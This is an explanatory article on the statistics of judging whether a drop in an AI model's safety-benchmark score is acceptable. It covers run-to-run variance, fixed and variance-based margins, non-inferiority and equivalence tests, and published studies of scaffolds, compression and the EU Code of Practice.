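# Setting acceptable drops in AI safety scores from the baseline model's run-to-run variability

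## What does it mean for a drop in a safety score to be acceptable?

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, most of them requests that a language model ought to refuse, together with a rule for judging the answers. Developers use it to measure how safely a model behaves, and they need to rerun it whenever they update the model, fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Changes made for reasons unrelated to safety can still make a model less safe. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that two small open models complied with more harmful requests after being fine-tuned on ordinary instruction data from which safety-related questions had been removed.

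The developer compares the safety score of a *candidate model*, the new version under test, with that of a *baseline model*, which it has already accepted. Someone must decide how large a drop in the score is acceptable. One way is to set a fixed number of points. Another is to run the baseline model several times, measure how much its score varies from run to run, and accept a drop of up to some multiple of that variation.

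### From answers to a score

SORRY-Bench, the benchmark that Fraser and colleagues used, has 440 unsafe instructions, ten in each of 44 categories of risk. The model answers all of them, and a second language model, the judge, classifies each answer by whether it gave substantial help with the request. The benchmark's makers trained the judge on 2,640 examples labelled by people. The benchmark score is the percentage of requests that the model fulfilled, so a higher score is worse. The reverse is a *safety score*, the percentage of prompts that the model answers safely, so a higher score is better. A *run* is one complete pass through the benchmark, including judging.

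A model usually gets a different score on a second run because it picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Fraser and colleagues ran the same models five times each at a temperature of 0.7, and the scores varied enough that a researcher's conclusion could depend on getting a lucky run. When prompted twice for insults aimed at Asian students, one of their fine-tuned models scolded the user the first time and wrote xenophobic abuse the second.

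Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how common such reversals are. He tested four models on 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures, with five random seeds (the numbers that initialize random sampling) at each temperature. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received different verdicts under different combinations of temperature and seed. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so the seed should make no difference, but the verdicts on 5% to 12% of prompts still changed between seeds. Larsen attributes this to tiny differences in the arithmetic on graphics chips and to inconsistency in the judge.

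Many of these flips cancel out in the total score. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran an automated judge on the same prompts and answers from a general benchmark with no safety content. The overall score moved by about a point, while 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed. The total can change more than this, though. For the safe models tested in *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), the score from a single run differed from the ten-run figure by 8.3 points on average, on a scale of 0 to 100. With nine runs the gap was 0.9 points, partly because those nine are among the ten runs that make up the reference.

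### Standard deviation, standard error and margin

In a hypothetical example, a benchmark has 400 harmful prompts, so each prompt is worth a quarter of a point. The baseline averages 95.0% safe over 10 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between runs. The candidate averages 94.1% over 10 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The observed drop in the average is 0.9 points.

The *run-to-run standard deviation* measures how much one model's scores vary between runs. A typical baseline run lands about 0.8 points from the average, or roughly three prompts out of 400. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 95% of runs fall between 93.4% and 96.6%. The 0.8 is an estimate from ten runs, written s, of the true standard deviation, σ, which is unknown. Another thirty runs would make the estimate more precise but would not tend to make it smaller, because the model's scores would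 vary as much as before.

The *standard error* describes how uncertain an average is, and it does shrink with more runs. For an average of n runs it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of n:

0.8 / √10 ≈ 0.25 points.

With 40 runs, the baseline's standard error would be 0.13. The candidate's standard error is 0.9 / √10, or 0.28. The standard error of the difference between two independent averages is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which here is 0.38 points.

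The variability discussed so far comes from repeated runs on the same 400 prompts, but a different 400 would also have given a different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger imagined pool. By its formula, a single run that scores 95% on 400 prompts has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. More runs on the same prompts cannot remove the part of this error that comes from the choice of prompts.

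A *margin*, by contrast, is the largest true drop that the developer decides to tolerate. The developer sets it before anyone tests the candidate. The true drop is the gap that would remain between the two averages after an unlimited number of runs, and the observed 0.9 is an estimate of it.

The size of a margin based on measured noise depends heavily on which measure of noise is used. Twice the baseline's standard deviation is 1.6 points, while twice the standard error of its ten-run average is 0.5 points and would keep falling towards zero as the developer ran more tests. Both measures are used in practice. For example, *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) sets its margin to at least twice the standard error of the original model's score due to the choice of prompts.

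### Three questions about one drop

In the example, the difference between baseline and candidate is detectable, but only narrowly. The observed drop is 2.4 times its standard error, and a 95% confidence interval (the range of true drops reasonably compatible with the data) runs from 0.1 to 1.7 points, just excluding zero.

According to *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), the dominant practice when comparing models is to report one accuracy figure for each and declare the higher one better. Chandrahas reanalysed a published ranking of nine models on a knowledge test of 14,042 questions. After allowing for the number of comparisons, he found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models could have been noise. The largest of those three gaps was 1.3 points.

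Whether the drop is smaller than a given margin is a separate question, which can't be answered until someone states the margin. An observed drop of 0.9 points is below a margin of 2 points, but the true drop could be larger than the observed one, so the comparison has to account for uncertainty. A *non-inferiority test* does this for drops alone, while an *equivalence test* does it for changes in both directions, usually with two one-sided tests (TOST).

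Whether a drop of that size is acceptable also depends on whether it would harm anyone. A fall from 95.0% to 94.1% means that unsafe answers rise from 5.0% to 5.9% of the total, an increase of nearly a fifth. If a million real requests resembled the benchmark's prompts, which is a big assumption, the candidate would give 9,000 more unsafe answers than the baseline. How bad that is depends on what the answers contain, which a count of unsafe answers doesn't measure. Fraser and colleagues describe two fine-tuned models that both "fulfilled" a request for political insults. One produced a harmless remark about the economy and the other a string of abuse, and an automated toxicity rating put them at 0.04 and 0.90 out of 1. The benchmark counts both as the same failure. A single new answer with working instructions for a weapon would also count as one failure and lower a model's score by a quarter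 of a point.

The answer to both of the first two questions can be yes. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside scaffolds, the software that wraps a model and breaks its work into steps. Gringras registered a margin of 2 points in either direction before collecting the data. Two of the three scaffolds lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 points. That drop was statistically significant, because the study had about 60,000 scored answers, and it was also demonstrably inside the margin. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026), a guide to equivalence testing for biologists, points out that large samples can detect differences too small to matter.

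Ideally, the margin would come from the answer about harm. Tomek and colleagues would start from the smallest effect that matters, which they say depends on the research context and the consequences of acting on a result. In one of their examples, a drug halves a muscle's force. Earlier work suggests that the muscle's pH would have to fall by about 0.3 to cause that loss, so a researcher who wants to rule out acidity as the cause can set the margin conservatively at 0.1. This margin is based on how acid affects muscle, not on the noise of the pH meter. For a refusal benchmark, it is much harder to work out how much real-world harm a given drop in score would lead to, which is a large part of why people look elsewhere for a margin.

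### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equally safe

Without a margin for acceptable drops, it is unreliable to accept a candidate just because an ordinary significance test finds no significant difference. The test assumes that the two models are equal and rejects this only if the data would be surprising under that assumption. With few data, hardly any result would be surprising, so the test can easily miss a real drop in safety.

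Suppose that the two models in the example had produced exactly the same averages and standard deviations, but from a different number of runs.

| Runs of each model | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for the true drop | Significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.70 | −1.0 to 2.8 | No |
| 5 | 0.54 | −0.3 to 2.1 | No |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.1 to 1.7 | Yes |
| 40 | 0.19 | 0.5 to 1.3 | Yes |

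The observed drop is 0.9 points in every row. With three runs each, the developer could truthfully report no significant difference, even though the data were compatible with anything from a candidate one point safer than the baseline (a negative drop) to one 2.8 points less safe. At the less safe end of that range, unsafe answers would have risen from 5.0% to 7.8%, an increase of more than half. The shortcut also gives a developer who wants the candidate to pass a reason to test it as little as possible.

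Medical trials can have the same problem. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from enlarged veins. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100. This gave them a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about existed, which is about the chance of a false positive at the usual threshold when there is no difference. They still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval allowed for cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

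*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared two compressed versions of one language model on 1,000 school mathematics problems. Their scores differed by 0.58 points, which developers would ordinarily report as a tie. But the 95% interval for the difference ran from 2.24 points in one direction to 1.34 in the other. Singh calculated that, even if the versions were truly identical, it would have taken 2,730 problems to have a good chance of showing that they were within 2 points of each other. The evaluation was too small to settle the question, but Singh notes that this is not evidence that the versions differ. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matches its original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

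### Two rules for the margin

A claim that a candidate is safe enough therefore needs a margin, and there are two simple rules for setting one.

- **Fixed margin:** accept the candidate if a test shows that its true drop is smaller than a set number of points, for example 2.
- **Variance-based margin:** accept the candidate if a test shows that its true drop is smaller than k times s, where s is the baseline's run-to-run standard deviation and k is a multiplier chosen beforehand.

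A fixed margin is appealing because anyone can see how large a drop it allows, in the same units as the score. Gringras uses a margin of 2 points. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026), which tests whether a technique for speeding up models changes their behaviour on safety tasks, uses 3.

A variance-based margin is appealing because its scale comes from the measurement itself, so the developer does not have to pick an arbitrary number of points. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) makes a similar argument in a neighbouring field. It tests whether a language model can replace one of several human annotators, and sets the margin at a fraction of the humans' own variability, which it argues is realistic and easy to interpret.

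In the running example, a multiplier of 2 gives a margin of 1.6 points, slightly stricter than the fixed margin of 2 points. On a noisier benchmark, where the baseline's standard deviation was 1.5 points, the same multiplier would give a margin of 3 points.

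## How are tolerances for safety scores chosen today?

European Union rules let a developer skip some checks on a new AI model if it is about as safe as one that has already met the rules. The exemption is in a Code of Practice that independent experts wrote to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code was published on 10 July 2025, and signing it is voluntary. The Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the whole Code, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter matters only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

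### "Similarly safe or safer"

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines when a model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model in Appendix 2.2 of its safety chapter. One condition is that the new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The assessment also covers how similar the two models are in other respects.

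The condition is "no higher" because these benchmarks measure capabilities that create risk, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. They test whether a model could help with something dangerous, whereas refusal benchmarks test whether it would. A lower capability score is safer, so the tolerance applies to a rise rather than a drop.

The Code gives no number for the negligible margin, and its wording allows two readings. In statistics, a margin of error usually means the uncertainty around a measurement, which shrinks with more testing. If a model answers 40% of questions correctly, the margin of error is about 7 points either way on a benchmark of 200 questions and about 2 points on one of 2,000. On this reading, a developer that tested less would get a wider allowance, though a regulator could object that 7 points isn't negligible. On the other reading, the effect on risk must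 be negligible, so the margin would be the largest rise in capability that makes no practical difference to risk, however precise the measurement.

The Code also calls for "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for uncertainty, which seems to count against the first reading because a safety margin normally makes approval harder. If the comparison is uncertain by 3 points, a cautious assessor would want the new model to score about 3 points below the limit rather than allow it 3 points extra. The Code doesn't put a number on this margin either.

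These undefined quantities matter because a developer's own judgement that a difference in scores is negligible can determine whether outsiders examine its model. Appendix 3.5 normally requires a developer to have independent external evaluators test its model, but it exempts similarly safe models and developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer of a similarly safe model also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, has published a template safety framework based mainly on the Code, with a separate section on similarly safe models.

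### A fixed margin of 2 points

Researchers have been more specific. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras compared models working alone with the same models inside scaffolds, using a fixed margin of 2 points. He chose 2 points because he thinks it is the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model, and because it is smaller than the spread between models on any of his benchmarks. The first reason is a judgement about what decision-makers would care about, and he doesn't derive it from any estimate of harm. The second shows only that the margin is small compared with differences between models that companies have already released.

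The study used three scaffolds. ReAct lets the model work in a loop with simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, which the first copy may then revise. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately and combines the results.

A scaffold counted as equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for its change in score lay entirely between −2 and +2 points. With all models and benchmarks pooled, ReAct's interval ran from −1.2 to −0.3 and the multi-agent scaffold's from −1.4 to −0.3, so both passed. Map-reduce failed because it lowered the pooled score by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

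Gringras also named margins of 1, 3 and 5 points to check how much the choice of 2 matters. For the pooled scores, margins of 3 or 5 points would lead to the same conclusions as 2. At 1 point, neither ReAct nor the multi-agent scaffold would be equivalent, because both intervals extend below −1.

The results for individual benchmarks are much less reassuring than the pooled ones. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The sycophancy benchmark tests whether a model resists agreeing with the user's opinions. The last benchmark, a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench, tests whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that look harmful. The table gives the change in score in points, with the 90% interval in brackets. Bold marks results equivalent within a 2-point margin.

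| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBQ | **−0.2 (−0.7 to 0.3)** | −7.6 (−8.6 to −6.5) | −8.3 (−9.2 to −7.5) |
| Sycophancy | **0.3 (−1.1 to 1.7)** | 2.1 (0.9 to 3.3) | 0.2 (−1.5 to 2.1) |
| TruthfulQA | **0.6 (−0.1 to 1.3)** | 4.1 (3.2 to 5.1) | −19.4 (−20.5 to −18.1) |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | −5.2 (−6.4 to −4.1) | **−0.5 (−1.2 to 0.3)** | 6.7 (5.0 to 8.4) |

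Only 4 of the 12 comparisons were equivalent. The multi-agent scaffold's pooled score fell by only 0.8 points because gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy partly offset a large loss on BBQ, a bias test. A developer that applied the margin only to the pooled score would have accepted a scaffold that lowered the BBQ score by more than 7 points.

Based on the intervals in the table, 1 of the 12 comparisons would be equivalent with a margin of 1 point, 5 with a margin of 3 points, and 6 with a margin of 5 points. The other six changes are too large for any of these margins.

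Some of the comparisons failed because the score went up, as with the multi-agent scaffold's 4-point gain on TruthfulQA. A non-inferiority test, which only checks whether a drop larger than the margin can be ruled out, is usually more relevant to someone deciding whether to accept an update. With the same 2-point margin, 8 of the 12 comparisons would pass it. But a lower score on XSTest/OR-Bench can mean that the model has become more reluctant to answer harmless questions rather than more dangerous, because three quarters of the prompts are ones it should answer.

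Pooling results across models also hides differences between them. The multi-agent scaffold lowered the average scores of GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 by 3.9 points each and raised Llama 4's by 3.8. On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce hardly changed the average across models, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8.

One practical reason to pool anyway is that a 2-point margin requires a lot of data. Gringras calculated that for one model on one benchmark, with a baseline of 90%, 500 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 5.8 points. He calls this estimate pessimistic because it doesn't account for both conditions using the same questions. Even so, a developer with one model and a few hundred prompts would struggle to show that a drop was under 2 points.

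Gringras argues against basing a deployment decision on a single combined score. He estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably such a score would distinguish the models if the benchmarks and scaffolds changed. The estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, so the score could distinguish the models very well or hardly at all.

His margin is unrelated to run-to-run variation. In the main study, each model answered each question once per configuration, at temperature zero where the model supported it, and the confidence intervals come from resampling the questions. The study therefore provides no run-to-run standard deviation from which to calculate a variance-based margin for comparison.

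### The same margin at different baselines

Gringras points out that a fixed margin has different implications for a model that scores 98% and one that scores 70%. A 2-point drop doubles the number of unsafe answers at 98% but raises it by only about 7% at 70%. Scores on his own benchmarks vary widely, with models averaging 83.5% on TruthfulQA and 33.8% on sycophancy without a scaffold. He responds by reporting results for each benchmark separately, which lets readers take the baseline into account, but he uses a 2-point margin for all of them.

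Another approach is to define the tolerance as a relative change in risk. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) wanted to know whether two models could be equally toxic on average and in their worst tenth of answers, but still differ in how extreme their rarest answers were. Zhou had four open models continue 30,000 prompts each and used an automated classifier to estimate the probability that each continuation was toxic. Comparing the models this way required a definition of "equally toxic".

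Zhou set the tolerance for the average at 0.10 in log-odds, where the log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Adding 0.10 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.105, which raises the probability of a rare event by about 10%. The models' baseline toxicity was around 0.003, so the tolerance allowed a rise to about 0.0033. Zhou argues that this rise is negligible in practice because it is well below the typical gaps between models on toxicity benchmarks.

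If a developer applied the same tolerance to the share of unsafe answers on a benchmark, the margin would change with the baseline:

| Baseline safety score | Unsafe answers after a 2-point drop | Drop equal to 0.10 in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 2% rises to 4% | 0.2 points |
| 95% | 5% rises to 7% | 0.5 points |
| 70% | 30% rises to 32% | 2.1 points |

At 70% the relative tolerance is about the same as Gringras's 2 points, but at 98% it is ten times stricter. In the running example, the baseline scores 95.0%, so the relative tolerance would be 0.5 points. The observed drop of 0.9 points exceeds that but is smaller than both the fixed margin of 2 points and the variance-based margin of 1.6 points.

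The stricter margin is harder to test. At a baseline of 98%, a drop of 0.2 points is less than one prompt out of 400, so a 400-prompt benchmark would need a very large number of runs to measure it, and the result would apply only to those prompts. A relative tolerance also doesn't determine how much harm is acceptable. A 10% rise in a rare failure may be trivial for a research model with a few users but serious for a product with hundreds of millions.

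For the worst tenth of answers, Zhou allowed a rise of 0.20 in log-odds, or about 22% in the odds, partly because estimates for the worst answers vary more than estimates of the average. With a strict tolerance, the verdict would depend on the width of the confidence interval rather than the real difference between the models. Zhou thus let measurement noise loosen the tolerance, a disputed idea that variance-based margins also use. But Zhou set the second tolerance by doubling the first, not by calculating it from a measured standard deviation. Zhou repeated the analysis with both tolerances halved and doubled, and the main conclusion held each time.

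### Margins chosen late, and margins that hardly matter

When a tolerance is chosen matters as well as why. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, studied harmful tool calls, in which a model uses software to do something it should refuse to do, such as screening out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods. They adjusted models' internal activations to make these calls more or less common. They calculated the adjustment once from the original model's behaviour and once from a compressed copy's, and compared the effects.

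Bonás and colleagues used a margin of 7 points for calling the two versions equivalent, which a reviewer suggested after they had already looked at the main results. All five comparisons fell inside the margin, but one interval ran from −5.5 to 1.8 points, so that comparison would have failed with a margin of 5. On one model, Ministral-3-8B, the adjustments changed the rate of harmful calls by only 5.6 to 6.9 points in total. The 7-point margin is larger than that whole effect, so it is a weak test for this model. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and acknowledge that nobody had independently established that 7 points was negligible.

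The same study also used a 5-point tolerance to screen adjustments, rejecting any that lowered a model's accuracy on ordinary tool tasks by more than that. The researchers measured the drop on 86 cases, where 5 points is about four cases. They compared the observed drop with the limit but didn't require a confidence interval to lie inside it. They note that passing this check doesn't establish non-inferiority. When they later tested the chosen adjustments on 914 other cases, the largest drop was 2.8 points.

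Sometimes the measured effect is so far from the margin that the exact margin doesn't matter. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* examines how calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, changes when a company reveals the model's probabilities for only the few most likely next words. The margin, set in advance, was 0.02. The largest change was 0.00006, more than 300 times smaller, so almost any margin would have led to the same conclusion. Changing how the probabilities were combined into a single confidence figure shifted the error by 0.15 to 0.29, at least seven times the margin.

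A third part of the audit used the Brier score, another measure of the quality of a model's confidence, with a margin of 0.015 and 198 difficult science questions. All three comparisons were inconclusive. In one of them the interval excluded zero, which was evidence of a difference, but the data didn't show whether the difference was larger or smaller than the margin. Choosing the margin in advance stops researchers from fitting it to the results, but it doesn't ensure that they have enough data to tell whether a difference exceeds it.

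A cut-off for raising an alarm differs from a margin for approval, even when both are in points. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested compressed versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. It counted a version as a hidden danger if its quality score fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. Nine versions met this definition, with refusal rates that fell by 12 to 68 points.

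The drops are so large that the choice of 10 points hardly affects Kadadekar's conclusion that good quality scores can't replace safety tests. But 10 points would be a poor standard for approving a model, because a model could fall from 95% safe to 86% without being flagged, even though its unsafe answers had nearly tripled from 5% to 14%.

### Do developers use variance-based margins?

None of these works sets its margin at a multiple of the baseline's run-to-run standard deviation. Zhou uses a looser tolerance for the worst answers, and *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* requires a margin of at least twice a standard error. Both rules are related, but in both cases the noise comes mainly from the choice of prompts, not from repeated runs of the same model on the same prompts.

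The sources also include no example of a developer using a variance-based margin to approve a release. This is only weak evidence about what developers do, because apart from the Code and the guides to it, the sources are research papers. A developer's rule would be more likely to appear in internal documents or in a system card (also called a model card), the report that a company publishes with a new model.

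Readers can judge a drop by the developer's own standard only if the system card gives confidence intervals, results from repeated runs, and the tolerance, along with when and why the developer chose it. None of the compression claims that Singh audited included a tolerance.

Gringras also objects that developers run the safety benchmarks in model cards on the bare model, even though many people use models inside scaffolds. He proposes a standard scorecard with a separate safety score for each benchmark and each way of deploying the model. The scorecard would also record whether the researchers registered their plans in advance and whether the people or programs scoring the answers knew which system had produced them. The items he lists don't include a tolerance. He writes that AI companies have yet to adopt the scorecard.

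## How does a test show that a drop is smaller than a margin?

Most medical trials test for a difference between two treatments, but sometimes investigators expect little or none. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* gives the example of a simpler operation that should work about as well as the standard one. Similarly, a developer who wants a compressed language model because it is cheaper needs to show only that it isn't much less safe.

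Unlike an ordinary significance test, a non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the candidate's true drop is at least as large as the margin. The developer accepts the candidate only if the data would be surprising under that assumption, so a developer who collects too little data will usually be unable to accept it.

The null hypothesis is that the true drop, δ, is at least as large as the margin, m (δ ≥ m), and the alternative is that it is smaller (δ < m). *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* sets out the same hypotheses for comparing a new medical service with an existing one. The test is simplest when m is a fixed number, such as 2 points. A margin calculated from the baseline's measured variation is itself an estimate, which complicates the test.

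### The calculation for a fixed margin

The test measures how far the observed drop, d, lies below the margin, in standard errors:

t = (m − d) / SE

In the running example, the observed drop is 0.9 points and its standard error is 0.38. With a margin of 2 points, t is (2 − 0.9) / 0.38, or 2.9, which is above the 1.74 needed to pass at the usual 5% level. The threshold would be 1.645 if the developer knew the true standard deviations, but ten runs of each model give only estimates. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a guide for psychologists, gives the correction for two groups with different standard deviations, which here means using a t-distribution with about 17.8 degrees of freedom.

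The candidate therefore passes. The p-value is about 0.005, so if the true drop were exactly 2 points, a result at least this favourable would occur about once in 200 experiments. With a margin of 1 point, t is only 0.26 and the p-value is 0.40, so the candidate fails. Failing doesn't show that the true drop is more than 1 point. The observed drop is less than 1 point, but it is too close to the margin for ten runs to show that the true drop is also less.

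A *false pass* means accepting a candidate whose true drop is at least as large as the margin. At the 5% level, the chance of a false pass is 5% if the true drop equals the margin and lower if the true drop is larger.

An equivalent method is to calculate an upper bound for the true drop and compare it with the margin:

0.9 + 1.74 × 0.38 ≈ 1.56 points.

The candidate passes if the developer set a margin above 1.56 points beforehand. The 1.56-point bound is also the upper end of the 90% confidence interval, which leaves out 5% at each end. The table shows what would happen with different numbers of runs but the same averages and standard deviations.

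| Runs of each model | 90% interval for the true drop | 2-point margin | 1-point margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | −0.6 to 2.4 | Fail | Fail |
| 5 | −0.1 to 1.9 | Pass | Fail |
| 10 | 0.2 to 1.6 | Pass | Fail |
| 40 | 0.6 to 1.2 | Pass | Fail |

With three runs of each model, an ordinary test finds no significant difference, but the candidate still fails at both margins. To pass the 1-point margin with an observed drop of 0.9 points, the developer would need about 390 runs of each model, or 156,000 answers from each.

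The confidence level matters when a result is close to the margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends a 95% interval, which is stricter than a 90% interval because it leaves out only 2.5% at each end. In the example, the 95% interval ends at 1.70 points, so with a fixed margin of 1.6 points the result would pass using the 90% interval and fail using the 95% one. The guide also recommends basing the margin on something substantive, and lists "a known noise floor" as one option that is easier to defend than a round number.

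The developer can't choose the margin after seeing that the bound is 1.56. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each of its results would have passed, but it calls these figures exclusion bounds and doesn't claim equivalence. This reporting practice seems right to me, because the developer can rule out a drop of 1.56 points or more without having set a margin beforehand, but calling the drop acceptable requires a standard that the data didn't influence.

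### Testing in both directions

An equivalence test must also rule out a large rise in the score. The usual procedure, TOST, adds a second one-sided test with the null hypothesis δ ≤ −m. For a 2-point margin in the running example, the second t is (0.9 + 2) / 0.38, or 7.6, so the candidate passes easily. The candidate must pass both tests, so the overall p-value is the larger of the two, 0.005. The marginaleffects statistics package reports all three p-values, as its guide *Equivalence Tests* shows.

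Running both tests at 5% keeps the overall chance of a false result at no more than 5%, rather than 10%, because the true change can't be both a drop of at least 2 points and a rise of at least 2 points. At most one of the null hypotheses is true, so at most one can be wrongly rejected. This is why the matching interval is 90% rather than 95%.

In one of Lakens's examples, researchers repeated a study that had found that seeing organic food made people's moral judgements harsher. The two groups in the repeat averaged 5.25 and 5.22 on a 7-point scale, and TOST ruled out a difference of 0.384 points in either direction. The researchers chose 0.384 because the original study would have had a 33% chance of detecting an effect of that size. They therefore based the margin on the original study's sensitivity rather than on how much a moral judgement must change to matter. A variance-based margin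 is similarly derived from the properties of a measurement rather than from how large a drop matters.

For safety scores, the two-sided test makes most sense when a change is supposed to have no effect. Speculative decoding, for example, speeds up a model by having a smaller one draft its words, and its strict form should leave the answers unchanged apart from rounding errors. A higher or lower refusal rate would then be a sign of a fault, so *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* applies its 3-point margin in both directions.

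A rise in refusals can also be a fault if the model starts refusing harmless requests. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) counts newly refused harmful prompts separately from newly refused harmless ones. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) measures over-refusal on a separate set of 913 harmless prompts. The base model refused 1.33% of them and a second model, SafeMoE-XL, refused 1.86%, a difference of about five prompts.

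When a benchmark has both harmful and harmless requests, I think two non-inferiority tests are better than one equivalence test on the combined score. The developer can set one margin for the fall in refusals of harmful requests and another for the rise in refusals of harmless ones. If a model refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones, the two changes might cancel out in the combined score.

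The equivalence test also needs more data than the non-inferiority test. If the candidate in the running example were identical to the baseline, ten runs of each would give it about an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test with a 1-point margin, but only about a 60% chance of passing the equivalence test. The equivalence test fails if chance pushes the observed difference too far in either direction.

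Neither test can make up for a benchmark that can't reveal a difference. Medical researchers call this problem a lack of assay sensitivity. If all 400 prompts were so blatantly harmful that even a badly weakened model refused them, the candidate would pass either test at any reasonable margin.

### Pairing the answers by prompt

The standard error of 0.38 covers only the variation between runs on these 400 prompts. A claim about harmful requests in general also has to include the uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

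Both models answer the same prompts, which makes this uncertainty smaller than it would be with two separate sets. If the sample happens to contain unusually tricky prompts, both scores fall together and the difference changes less. To take advantage of this, the developer compares the verdicts one prompt at a time. Let b be the number of prompts that only the baseline answers safely, c the number that only the candidate answers safely, and N the total. Then:

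- observed drop: d = (b − c) / N
- discordance: p_d = (b + c) / N
- standard error of the drop: √((p_d − d²) / N)

The last formula comes from giving each prompt a value of +1 if only the baseline is safe, −1 if only the candidate is safe and 0 if the verdicts agree. The average of these values is the drop. The average of their squares is the discordance, since +1 and −1 both square to 1. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average.

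If the baseline answers 380 prompts safely in a single run and the candidate answers 376 in its own single run, the drop is 1 point, but its uncertainty depends on how many verdicts changed between the two models.

| Safe only with baseline | Safe only with candidate | Discordance | Standard error | Approximate upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 | 1% | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 8 | 5% | 1.12 | 2.8 |
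| 24 | 20 | 11% | 1.66 | 3.7 |

Treating the models as if they had answered separate sets of prompts would give a standard error of 1.61 in every row. Pairing therefore reduces the standard error a lot when the models mostly agree and not at all when they fail on completely different prompts. None of the three rows would pass a 2-point margin. The first seems to pass under the bell-curve approximation, but that approximation is poor with only four changed verdicts, and a more exact calculation gives an upper bound of about 2.3 points.

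With ten runs of each model, the developer can average each prompt's verdicts before taking the differences. Averaging removes much of the noise from random word choice, but the uncertainty from the choice of prompts remains. The developer also has to record which verdict belongs to which prompt. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) used TOST with a 5-point margin on only three runs per condition. The researchers had results for 5,000 individual problems but hadn't linked them across conditions, so they couldn't run a paired test. They call their equivalence claim suggestive for that reason.

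### How much do compressed models' answers change?

The best evidence on discordance comes from Singh, whose audit of compression claims found no margins stated in advance. He collected 1,707 comparisons from public records, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The models ranged from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The median discordance, which Singh calls churn, was 12.0%, and the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. Churn was about 5.4 times the net change because answers that became right offset most of those that became wrong.

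In 145 of the comparisons the two accuracy figures were identical, but in 128 of those some individual answers had changed. In the most extreme case, on 198 geography questions, the compressed model got 34 wrong that the original model had answered correctly, and 34 right that the original had missed.

Compression now causes less churn. Median churn was 13.7% in 1,398 comparisons based mainly on 2023-era models, and 4.8% in 309 comparisons of compressed versions of Llama 3.1. The net change shrank in the same proportion, so the ratio of churn to net change was about 5.2 in both groups. Singh could show equivalence within 2 points for only 4.9% of the older comparisons and 17.2% of the newer ones, and could show neither equivalence nor a difference for 69% of the older comparisons and 78% of the newer ones. Many of these evaluations were small, since a benchmark such as MMLU, a broad test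 of academic knowledge, counts as 57 separate subject tests.

People chose to publish these records, and the newer group comes from a single company. Their benchmarks cover knowledge and reasoning rather than safety, and Singh warns against applying his churn figures to others.

Singh ran a controlled comparison of two popular compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which both use a small sample of text to decide how to round the model's weights. He repeated the compression with five different samples for each of eight combinations of model and benchmark. In five of the eight, changing the sample was enough to reverse which method scored higher. A test of one compressed model therefore covers only that file, and if the developer compresses the model again with the same method but a different sample, the new file should have its own test.

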